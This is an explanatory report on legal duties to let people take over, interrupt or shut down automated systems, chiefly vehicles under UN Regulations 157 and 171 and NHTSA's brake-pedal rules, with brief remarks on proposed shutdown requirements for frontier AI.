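# Human override requirements in law, from vehicles, drones, medical devices and industrial robots to frontier AI

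## What the law means by takeover, interruption and shutdown

An override requirement is a legal duty to build or keep a way for people to take over, interrupt or shut down an automated system. Such duties are older than computers. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites a statute of 1893 in which the United States Congress made interstate railroads fit continuous brakes, so that the engineer could control the speed of the whole train from the locomotive. Regulators now apply duties of the same family to self-driving cars, drones, medical devices and factory robots. Legislators are arguing about whether to extend them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. (An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a browser or a company's files, instead of only producing text.)

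### Three different acts

Takeover means that a person assumes control and the activity continues. When a driver using cruise control touches the brake, the cruise control disengages and the driver controls the speed while the car keeps moving. Interruption halts the activity but leaves it ready to resume. If someone opens a dishwasher mid-cycle and then shuts the door, the cycle continues from the same point. Shutdown switches the system off or withdraws it, and restarting needs a separate decision. A gas engineer who finds a cracked flue turns off the boiler and labels it unsafe, and nobody may relight it until someone has repaired it and judged it fit to run.

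Takeover, interruption and shutdown require different equipment and different people. Takeover is of little use unless a person can do the task and has the controls for it. Interruption takes less skill, but the machine must be able to pause. Shutdown may take no skill, but someone must bear the loss of whatever the system was doing.

Policy documents often run the three together. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a checklist for scoring AI policies, has a single criterion for overriding a system's decisions, deactivating it and shutting it down, so a country's score cannot show which of these its law requires. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the EU's law on machinery, keeps them further apart. A machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, after which the power to its motors must go off. Where production calls for a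 halt with the power still on, the maker has to add monitoring that holds the machine in its stopped condition, which is interruption in a pure form. Shutdown has hardware of its own in another clause: a switch that isolates the machine from every energy source, lockable wherever reconnection could endanger somebody. Once a technician has padlocked that switch, restarting is a separate decision, and it belongs to whoever holds the key. (The emergency stop is a further device with its own rules.)

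### Where a stopped machine is safe

Stopping a machine helps only if it ends up in a condition where it does no harm, which engineers call the safe state. The safe state differs from machine to machine.

A robot arm is relatively easy to stop safely, because it cannot hit anyone once it is still. But an arm holding an engine block may drop it if the gripper loses power. The European Union's machinery law therefore forbids control systems that let a held piece fall, and it allows some circuits to stay live after isolation to keep holding parts.

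Switching off some machines can cause harm. If a drone's motors are cut a hundred metres up, it falls on whatever is underneath, so it has to keep flying until it reaches a safe state on the ground. Switching off a ventilator directly harms a patient who cannot breathe without it. The safe state is another way of getting air into the lungs, perhaps a simpler mode of the same machine or a nurse squeezing a bag. Perez adds the example of a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. Operators have to shut the plant down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause the release they wanted to prevent. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings high-risk AI systems to a safe state, but it does not specify what that state would be.

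An automated road vehicle that cannot go on driving must reach a stable, stopped state, usually called a minimal risk condition. (The UN texts of 2026 use "mitigated risk condition".) In January 2020, the vocabulary published by the British standards body BSI defined it as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision. In June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) changed this to a "stable, stopped condition" that serves to reduce the risk of a crash. The June wording is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a car has stopped. It is also a weaker safeguard, because a car at rest in the middle lane of a motorway at night is stable and stopped. Proposed guidance on the UN rules, recorded by the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, accepts stopping in lane as a possible outcome, along with stopping on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

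Who brings the car to that state depends on how much of the driving the system does. Engineers rate this on the scale in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation).

- **Levels 1 and 2.** The system helps with steering, speed or both, and a person is still the driver. A United Nations regulation on such assistance systems holds the driver responsible at all times and expects permanent monitoring of the road and the system.
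- **Level 3.** The system does the whole driving task while it is on, but it may hand the task back. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide, gives the example of a traffic-jam system that alerts the driver when the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins. The person must then respond in time and, according to the table of duties in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, decides whether and how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.
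- **Level 4.** The system drives only within set limits, such as one city or one type of road, and reaches the minimal risk condition without a person's help.
- **Level 5.** The system drives wherever a human driver could.

### From a statute to a working control

A statute usually sets out a duty without numbers. The EU machinery law, for example, requires a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop, but doesn't specify a stopping time or braking method. A regulation or technical standard fills such gaps. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes cutting the power immediately from slowing the machine under control before cutting the power. Countries and industries differ most in who checks that a product meets these requirements and whether the check happens before the product is sold.

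Under vehicle type approval, a maker may not sell a model until an authority has examined and approved its design. In the European Union, Regulation 2018/858 sets the procedure and incorporates the vehicle regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations under a 1958 treaty. The EU can also write technical requirements itself, as the European Commission (2022) did for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

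In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for vehicles that drive themselves completely, but they do not yet bind anyone. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, members of the 1958 treaty have six months to object, and only objections from more than a fifth of them, at least thirteen of the 62, can block the regulation. The text also departs from the usual pattern of numbers and tests. Japan's representative told the forum in March, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that it relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on the maker's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service and a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Authorities may well disagree about such an argument, even though they can all measure a braking distance the same way.

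American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards but does not approve vehicles before sale. This system saves cost and brings new safety technology to market sooner, according to NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*. NHTSA checks compliance after certification, through a testing programme it has run since 1968. The American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' lobby, calls type approval, in which a regulator approves a vehicle before sale, "verify-but-trust" and the American system "trust-but verify". It told a foreign regulator that many carmakers find the American system the more stringent of the two, though carmakers have an interest in saying so.

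NHTSA (2020) took the position that, under self-certification, the test procedures in its standards govern the agency's own testing, and a maker need not design a vehicle to work with them. A test that requires using a steering wheel or pedals therefore does not, by itself, keep a car without them off the market.

The forum voted twice on the driverless rules of June 2026 because the same text has to serve both systems. According to an AFP report carried by CTV News, members of the 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals, so a vehicle made in one country can be sold in another without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 treaty that has no such mutual recognition.

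European machinery law takes a third approach, which relies on harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the European Commission's request, and EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* notes that they supply most of the technical detail. If a maker follows one, authorities presume that the machine meets the parts of the law the standard covers. Makers of most machines carry out the whole assessment themselves, but the European Union lists two groups of riskier products. For one group, makers may assess themselves only if they have built to harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, or to substitutes that the Commission can write when the standards bodies fail to deliver. Otherwise an independent inspection company, called a "notified body", has to take part. A notified body always takes part for the other group, which consists of products with a serious inherent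 risk and a further cause for concern, such as missing standards or a pattern of similar fatal accidents. The consultancy IBF Solutions expected the first list of standards under the new law before the end of 2026.

Medical device review depends much more on the individual product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence about each of the riskiest devices before sale, often including clinical trials, and weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. Many moderate-risk devices go through a shorter review, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers can use recognised technical standards as part of their evidence. But meeting a standard for stop controls does not show that stopping the device is good for the patient, and a reviewer may object to a stop function as readily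 as to the lack of one.

### Five questions for any stop

An approved control may still sit unused, or the wrong person may use it. Perez argues that a switch is only a device, while stopping is something that institutions do, and proposes to examine any stop along four lines: what is technically possible to stop, who has the authority, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. Perez applied this to forty AI governance instruments, among them statutes, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, and none gives a complete account of when operation may resume. That omission is a good reason to make restarting a question of its own. In plainer words, then, five questions fit every regime:

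1. Who may stop the system?
2. What exactly stops?
3. On what sign?
4. In what end state?
5. Who may restart it?

Anyone present may press an escalator's stop button when they see a person in trouble. The steps stop, leaving an ordinary staircase, and staff restart them. At a chemical plant, trained operators shut down a whole process in sequence when a measured value crosses a threshold that engineers set in advance. The shutdown ends with heat and pressure under control, and the operators restart the process by a written procedure. Even at such plants, there have been problems over who has the authority to shut down. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refinery employers to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

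Some of these questions are harder to answer for software. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account, who can see the danger but cannot act on it. It is also harder to say exactly what stops when an agent is halted, because the tasks it has already scheduled and the instructions it has already sent remain. Machinery law addresses a physical version of this problem by requiring that, where machines work together, the stop control also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. After a stop for any reason, a person must deliberately operate a control to restart the machine, except that a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this creates no hazard.

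Regulators have given five main answers, each strongest in one field:

- For cars that share the driving with a person, the law keeps a driver who can take over at any moment.
- For driverless vehicles, regulators have begun to give up manual controls and to require instead that the vehicle stop itself.
- Industrial robots must have an emergency stop that works whatever the robot's controller is doing.
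- Drone rules rely on a remote pilot who can intervene or end the flight.
- Medical regulators judge each interruption by the harm it could do to the patient.

The law has no settled meaning for these terms in frontier AI, and it is still disputed whether developers should have a legal duty to be able to shut their models down at all. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. A bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July 2026.

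## The case for a driver who can take over at any moment

Traffic law requires drivers to keep a safe distance, give way where signs require it and stop after a collision. A court that punishes a driver for failing to do so assumes that the driver could have done it. Supporters of the driver's override argue from this assumption that the person legally responsible for where a car goes must have final control over it, since nobody can fairly be blamed for a crash they had no means to prevent. On this view, automation may do most of the driving as long as someone in the driver's seat can take back control.

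They also make the practical argument that engineers cannot foresee everything a car will meet. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 assistance systems, accepts that such a system may not recognise some road conditions and may not follow all the traffic rules of every country it drives in, which are too numerous and varied. The driver is supposed to make up for these limits by staying involved.

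Both arguments depend on the driver being able to use the control. A driver who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel can correct the car at once, while one absorbed in a film first needs time to look up and make sense of the traffic. Much of the law on Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away, is meant to guarantee that time.

### From the Vienna Convention to German law

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), signed in Vienna and in force since 1977, sets common traffic rules for its member countries. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and its fifth paragraph requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles, or guide their animals, at all times. Article 13 adds that drivers must have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out any manoeuvre the situation demands.

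Cruise control is compatible with these articles because the driver keeps watching the road. Level 3 systems are harder to reconcile with them because they let the driver turn to things other than driving. For this reason, the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament, concluded in 2018 that such systems had been impermissible or at least problematic under the law in force until shortly before then.

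To resolve this, Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria proposed an amendment, which the UN Secretary-General circulated in September 2014. The English text appears in *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), a notice in the Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad. The amendment adds a paragraph 5bis to Article 8. Under it, a system that influences how a vehicle drives satisfies the two articles on control if it conforms to the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

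People often summarise this amendment as a rule that the driver must be able to override the system, but the treaty makes override a condition only for systems that do not meet UN rules. For a system that does meet them, the duty to provide an override depends on the technical regulation, which governments can amend without reopening the treaty. The other route puts a great deal of weight on the override. A system that no UN regulation covers is compatible with the treaty's demand for control merely because the driver can turn it off, whether or not the driver is likely to notice that this is necessary. (The amendment left the requirement to have a driver alone; a later provision, Article 34bis, deals with that.)

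The change took effect for Germany on 23 March 2016, and on 21 June 2017 Germany added rules for Level 3 to its Road Traffic Act. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a briefing by the parliament's research service, lists the capabilities the act requires of the car. The driver must be able to override or deactivate the system at any time. The system must recognise when a person needs to drive and signal this to the driver by light, sound, touch or some other perceptible means, leaving enough time before it switches off. It must also alert a driver who uses it in a way its description rules out, for example on a country road when the maker designed it for motorways.

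The reinsurer Gen Re explained at the time that, under the act, whoever activates the system and uses it to control the car remains the driver, even while not steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over when the system issues a takeover request, or when they realise, or ought to realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. For example, a driver answering email while thick snow builds up on the windscreen probably cannot wait for a request.

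This permission does not extend to assistance systems. According to another paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, turning away from the road in a car with only assistance systems can still count as negligence.

Under German law, a car's keeper is liable for the damage it does regardless of fault, and a technical defect is normally no excuse. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this by proving that they took proper care. To help settle such disputes, the act requires the car to store its position, when the system was in use and any request to take over. A driver who looked away while the system was working properly therefore has a defence, but the stored data will include any request the driver ignored. The legislature also doubled the liability caps for damage caused by automated driving functions, to €10 million for injuries to people.

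### What counts as an override

German law does not specify how hard a driver must pull on the wheel or how many seconds the reserve should last. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) supplies most of that detail for what it calls automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed for long periods without driver input, on roads (in practice, motorways) that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

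The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the UN's treaty register lists 57 parties that apply it (United Nations, 2020). The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The limit rose to 130 km/h on 4 January 2023, according to the amendment history at GlobalAutoRegs. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself on the way to a safe stop. The clauses and numbers below come from the January 2023 text. The register shows amendments since then, most recently in January 2026.

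The regulation treats overriding the system and switching it off as separate events. In an override, the driver's input to a control takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active. The driver has the whole driving task only after the system is deactivated.

Turning the steering wheel overrides the system's steering once the driver's input passes a threshold of force and duration. The threshold is meant to prevent accidental overrides, such as when a knee or a sliding laptop knocks the wheel. The regulation doesn't specify the force or duration, so each maker chooses its own values and defends them to the technical service, the testing body that examines the car for the approval authority. The threshold must also vary with whether the driver is attentive. The system judges a driver attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking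 at the mirrors, or moving their head mainly for the driving task. Presumably a driver who is looking at the road should need less force than one who is not.

With a few exceptions for emergencies and failures, the driver must be able to override the system's speed control by braking harder than the system or by using the brake to hold the car at a standstill. The manufacturer may choose whether pressing the accelerator also overrides it, but if it does, the system must still meet the regulation's other requirements.

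If the driver presses the brake or accelerator past a threshold with no hands on the wheel, the car keeps steering and prompts the driver to take over. A pedal override deactivates the system only if the driver is holding the wheel. These rules are meant to ensure that the car never moves with nobody steering it. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for instance by requiring a long press, a double press or two inputs at once. The maker must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system goes off, which it can do by putting the switch on the steering wheel. Using the indicator also makes the car prompt the driver to take over, again with a threshold against unintended use.

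After deactivation, the car must not switch automatically to a lesser function that keeps steering or controlling speed, such as the lane-keeping assistance covered by UN Regulation 79, the older steering regulation. This precaution is sensible because a driver who has just taken over could otherwise believe they were steering when the car was still doing it. Emergency braking and stability control stay on.

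The regulation's introduction promises that the driver can override the system "at any time". The clauses themselves are less absolute:

- If the system detects that the driver's own input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or suppress that input.
- While the car is carrying out an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay deactivation until the danger of collision has passed.
- After a severe failure, the car may handle overrides differently, in ways that the maker has to declare and the technical service has to assess.

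The first two exceptions apply when a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not avoid it. They are easy to defend on safety grounds, since a startled driver may well swerve into the next lane. But they are hard to reconcile with the principle that the responsible person holds the final control, because they let the machine overrule the driver in the seconds when control matters most. The drafters evidently cared more about avoiding the crash than about following the principle strictly, so even the regime most committed to a human driver limits the driver's power to override.

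### Checking that the driver is still there

A driver who has fallen asleep or climbed into the back cannot use an override. The system therefore will not start unless the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over, and it must keep checking these conditions. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take back the driving.

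Availability is harder to measure than presence. The regulation treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. These signs include blinking, eye closure, deliberate movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. Once the driver counts as unavailable, the car must warn them immediately. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must issue a transition demand.

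If a driver passes out just after giving the last sign of availability, and the maker has used the longest intervals allowed, the car drives on for 30 seconds before it warns, another 15 before it issues the demand, and at least ten more before it starts to stop itself. The driver would therefore be unable to use the override for at least 55 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers almost 2 km. The car still drives itself and must avoid obstacles throughout, and makers are free to have it react sooner.

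The checks also can reveal little about what the driver is thinking. Someone who blinks and shifts in the seat while absorbed in a film counts as available under these criteria. This is deliberate, because drivers are expected to do other things. The regulation does require films and other entertainment on the car's own screens to stop as soon as a transition demand begins, but the car has no control over a phone or a book.

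### The ten seconds before the car stops itself

The car must recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control. When the handover point is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must prompt the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop before that point if the driver did nothing. For events not known in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects them. It must also do so immediately after any failure that stops it from meeting the regulation.

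The demand begins with a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must escalate and include a warning the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not normally stop.

A driver can respond by overriding the system in the ways described above, or by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, stopping where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began, unless the car or the system has failed severely, in which case it may begin immediately. The clause sets no latest time for starting the manoeuvre.

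During the manoeuvre the car should aim to slow at no more than 4 m/s², which is firm braking but short of an emergency stop. It may brake harder very briefly to jolt the driver awake, or after a severe failure. The hazard lights come on. A system that can change lanes should do so if necessary to reach a better stopping place, such as the hard shoulder. Other systems stop the car in its own lane.

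A car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) covers about 167 m in ten seconds. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) it covers about 361 m. Braking to a stop from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about nine seconds (36.1 / 4) and about 163 m (36.1² / (2 × 4)).

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking time at 4 m/s² | Braking distance | Total distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 4.2 s | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 6.6 s | 87 m | 351 m |
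| 130 km/h | 361 m | 9.0 s | 163 m | 524 m |

These totals assume that the car holds its speed for the ten seconds and then brakes at the limit in a straight line. Gentler braking or a lane change would increase the totals, and slowing down during the demand would reduce them. On these assumptions, a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before an exit where it could not continue.

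The driver cannot be the main protection against whatever is directly ahead. If a lorry drops its load 150 m in front of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car reaches it in about four seconds, long before the ten seconds are up. The regulation therefore makes the system responsible. While active, the system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it operates at, and it must keep managing the situation while it waits for the driver.

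So under Regulation 157, the takeover mostly serves to continue the journey. If the driver does not respond, the car stops, which is a nuisance and sometimes dangerous, but far less dangerous than a car out of control. In a severe failure, however, the regulation allows for the system no longer meeting its requirements, and requires only that it *aim* to enable a safe handover. The driver is then the backup, possibly with much less than ten seconds' notice. The regulation rests on the assumption that the takeover period is long enough. Takeover-time experiments and crash records are needed to show whether a driver who has been looking elsewhere could cope.

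Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted. These rules specify who may restart more fully than most do. They may also deter misuse, since drivers who habitually ignored the demand to take over would repeatedly end up stopped with the system off.

### A driver who never stops supervising

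Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies the same principle more strictly to Level 2. The driver stays responsible throughout, so the car never takes over the driving and never has to hand it back. An override is therefore only a temporary intervention by the driver using the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission.

Under Regulation 157, the car checks that an inattentive driver could take back control, while under Regulation 171 it checks that the driver is still engaged, by monitoring whether their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. A car under Regulation 171 warns a driver who disengages and comes to a complete stop if the driver does not respond.

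In principle, this arrangement fits the argument from responsibility better, because the person who answers for the car also controls it. But it depends on continuous attention, which people find hard to give to a machine that rarely requires intervention. The introduction to the United Nations text warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation. It also acknowledges that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly determine whether the driver is mentally engaged.

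The regulation's remedies are fairly weak. Makers must supply information on what the system can do, and should not advertise it in terms that national authorities consider misleading. But according to its own introduction, neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand the information.

Regulation 171 also differs from Regulation 79 in how authorities check compliance. Regulation 79 has specific requirements for each use of automated steering, so newer functions that did not fit them could not be approved. Regulation 171 has more general requirements. The maker describes its design, and the authority audits the maker's documents and tests the car on tracks and public roads. The maker also monitors cars already in use. Steering functions approved under Regulation 79 can remain under that regulation unless the maker declares them part of a broader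 assistance system.

### The cars that used the rule

Few cars have ever had a system approved under Regulation 157. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority told the parliament's research service in April 2026 that it had approved two systems. The first was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for the S-Class and the electric EQS. The regulation allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but Drive Pilot was limited to 60 km/h until 2025, when the authority allowed 95 km/h in the right-hand motorway lane behind another vehicle. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, introduced in the 7 Series in 2024, was limited to 60 km/h. Each option cost about €6,000.

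Both makers dropped their systems from new models in 2026, Mercedes with the new S-Class, announced in January, and BMW later with the revised 7 Series. In November, Padeanu (2026) reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW blamed weak demand but was continuing development. Mercedes has also removed Drive Pilot from the revised EQS, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article reposted on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网). Cars already sold with either system may still be on the road, but nobody has published how many there are. Neither the approval authority's registration figures nor the Federal Statistical Office's data identify them, so public data can't be used to calculate how often their drivers fail to take over or how often the cars crash.

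The Wissenschaftliche Dienste, citing press reports, attribute BMW's decision to expensive sensors and computers, low demand and a narrow range of uses. Buyers paid €6,000 for a system that let them look away only in slow motorway traffic. None of this shows that the takeover rules were unsafe, but they probably contributed to the poor value. A car that must keep driving itself for at least ten seconds after a takeover request, and then stop safely if nobody responds, needs much of the equipment of a driverless car, while its owner still has to stay belted in the driver's seat, awake and ready to drive.

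Differences between national laws may also have hurt sales. According to studies and industry groups cited by the research service, the lack of internationally harmonised rules is the largest obstacle to selling Level 3 and Level 4 cars. The 57 parties that apply Regulation 157 share rules on how makers build Level 3 cars, but the regulation expressly leaves it to other rules what a driver may do while the system is on. Germany settled that in 2017, but a country that has not could accept the car and still fine its driver for watching a film.

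Britain adds its own check before it puts a car on the government's list of self-driving vehicles. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a car approved under Regulation 157 for use in the United Kingdom should normally qualify, but the agency first reviews each approval for evidence that the system can follow British traffic rules and that the maker has validated it sufficiently in Great Britain. A listed car falls under a special insurance framework for vehicles that can drive themselves without a person controlling or monitoring them. Germany accepts the same override hardware, but its law treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver even while the system is driving.

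Mercedes's replacement for Drive Pilot is a Level 2 system that handles motorways, junctions and traffic lights for the whole trip, while the driver remains responsible and watches the road. The company wants to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, told journalists that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' needs, according to 凤凰网. He expected Level 4 cars to enter volume production only after 2030. Mercedes is already testing S-Class robotaxis on public roads in Abu Dhabi.

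## The case for driverless vehicles that stop themselves, without manual controls

Passengers in a robotaxi have not agreed to watch the road, may be asleep or drunk, and are not legally responsible for the driving. Neither argument for a driver's override therefore applies, because the vehicle carries no responsible driver whose control the law needs to protect and no attentive person who could compensate for what the system fails to recognise.

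Supporters of removing the controls also argue that a working brake pedal makes a driverless vehicle more dangerous, because a passenger stretching a leg could brake the car in fast traffic. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this accidental braking, and Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from another firm, adds that a passenger could press the pedal on purpose. Both base the argument on what a passenger could do rather than on crash records.

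A vehicle without a brake pedal must reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever it cannot continue driving. A pedal adds little if the vehicle does this reliably, and a passenger looking at a phone is a poor backup if it fails.

### How American law let go of the driver

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the federal safety standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The company worried that passengers who had such controls might try to override the self-driving system's decisions. NHTSA answered in February 2016 that it would regard that system, rather than any occupant, as the driver.

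Many rules that mention a driver made sense under this reading, but the brake standard did not. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 135, issued in 1995, covers the brakes of cars and light trucks. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026) quotes the relevant clause: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Software cannot use a foot control, so NHTSA told Google that the agency would have to amend the standard or grant an exemption. The requirement concerns the vehicle's design, so a manufacturer that certifies its own cars cannot treat it as only a test procedure.

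In December 2015, California's Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules that would have let the public use automated cars only with a licensed driver inside, ready to take over. This would have ruled out Google's design. The rules that took effect in April 2018 dropped that condition and allowed companies to test and deploy vehicles without a driver inside. Companies had to provide a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator, and a plan telling police and fire crews how to deal with the vehicle, including how to get it off the road. The vehicle still had to meet federal standards or hold an exemption from them, so a California permit did not remove the federal requirement for a brake pedal.

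NHTSA dealt with crash protection before crash avoidance. Its *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) was still asking the public how the agency could test crash avoidance standards on vehicles without manual controls. In March 2022, NHTSA issued a final rule amending 13 standards that protect occupants in a crash, some of which used terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel" that don't apply to a cabin without them. The rule made clear how these standards apply to a car without a steering wheel. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it keeps the existing level of protection and covers only the crashworthiness standards, so such a car still needed a brake pedal in 2022.

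Makers could ask for exemptions in the meantime. General Motors ended work on the Origin, a driverless shuttle, in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty over its lack of manual controls, according to TTNews' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Amazon's Zoox continued with its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel, and on 30 July 2026 federal regulators approved paid rides in it, subject to state and local permission, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

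NHTSA issued a notice of proposed rulemaking on 26 June 2026 that would limit the brake pedal requirement to vehicles with manual controls. Some outlets reported the change as settled, as in the Claims Journal headline *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). The agency encouraged the mistake by titling its press release *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. At a law firm's request, NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period from 27 July to 26 August, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Until one takes effect, the 1995 requirement applies, and a maker that wants to leave out the pedal needs an exemption.

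### What would replace the pedal

The proposal divides vehicles by whether they have "manually operated driving controls", a term NHTSA defined in the 2022 rule. Vehicles with these controls would remain subject to every existing requirement, even if software does all the driving. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car would therefore still have a pedal within reach of anyone sitting in the front. If the pedal is a hazard, the proposal would address it only in vehicles designed without manual controls.

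| | With manual controls | Without manual controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service brake control | Foot pedal | A part that turns the driving system's electronic command into braking input, such as a linear actuator |
| Start of stopping distance | Force on the pedal | Transmission of the electronic command |
| Brake input during tests | Specified pedal force | The maker's own specification |
| Who must be able to see the brake warning light | The driver | Occupants of every seat |
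| Longest permitted cold stop from 100 km/h | 70 m | 70 m |

In a vehicle without manual controls, on-board systems would have to operate both the service brake and the parking brake. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) quotes the agency as explaining that this rules out designs in which the braking signal "can only be sent from outside the vehicle". A vehicle designed that way would presumably have no brakes whenever its radio link failed. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle safety specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, says external commands are strictly precluded, but the quoted wording is narrower. A company could still let its control room stop the vehicle, as long as the vehicle could also brake without it.

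A car without a brake pedal needs a new starting point for measuring stopping distance, so the measurement begins at the braking command instead of when a driver presses the pedal. A 70 m stop from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) requires an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s² (27.8² / (2 × 70)). Each tenth of a second between the command and the first braking uses up 2.8 m of that distance, so a car with slow electronics would need stronger brakes.

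The measurement excludes anything that happens before the command. If the software takes two seconds to recognise a child in the road, the car travels 56 m before the measurement begins. NHTSA regards the two starting points as equivalent, and in one respect they are, since the old test didn't include a human driver's reaction time either. But American states examine human drivers separately, while no federal standard yet covers how an automated system drives. NHTSA is developing one, but for now the proposed test would establish only that the car can stop when commanded.

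Testers also lack an agreed substitute for a driver's emergency press on the brake pedal. The braking command could be a target deceleration, a torque request or an actuator position, and NHTSA would let the manufacturer choose. Shete identifies a harder problem in tests of overheated brakes, where an automated system can detect that the vehicle is slowing too little and increase the brake pressure, which may hide how much the brakes have weakened. The proposal does not specify whether testers should turn that compensation off.

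The parking brake would no longer have to work by friction, but it would still have to hold the vehicle on a 20 percent slope for five minutes. Once engaged, it would have to hold by purely mechanical means, so a parked vehicle would not roll if it lost electrical power.

Passengers would get a brake warning, but federal law would not guarantee them a way to stop the vehicle. Some companies told NHTSA that the warning matters only to whoever is driving, which in these vehicles is the software. The agency tentatively disagreed, reasoning that passengers need the warning to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. In a footnote, however, it took "no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to direct the vehicle to stop, or how the vehicle should respond.

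### The stop in the UN and EU rules

The Vienna Convention requires a driver, which raised the same difficulty as the American standards. Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, keeps the requirement but treats it as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic and applicable international technical rules and with domestic law on operation. NHTSA had done much the same for Google by interpreting the word "driver". The article applies only in the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so a driverless lorry that is legal in one country gains no right to enter the next.

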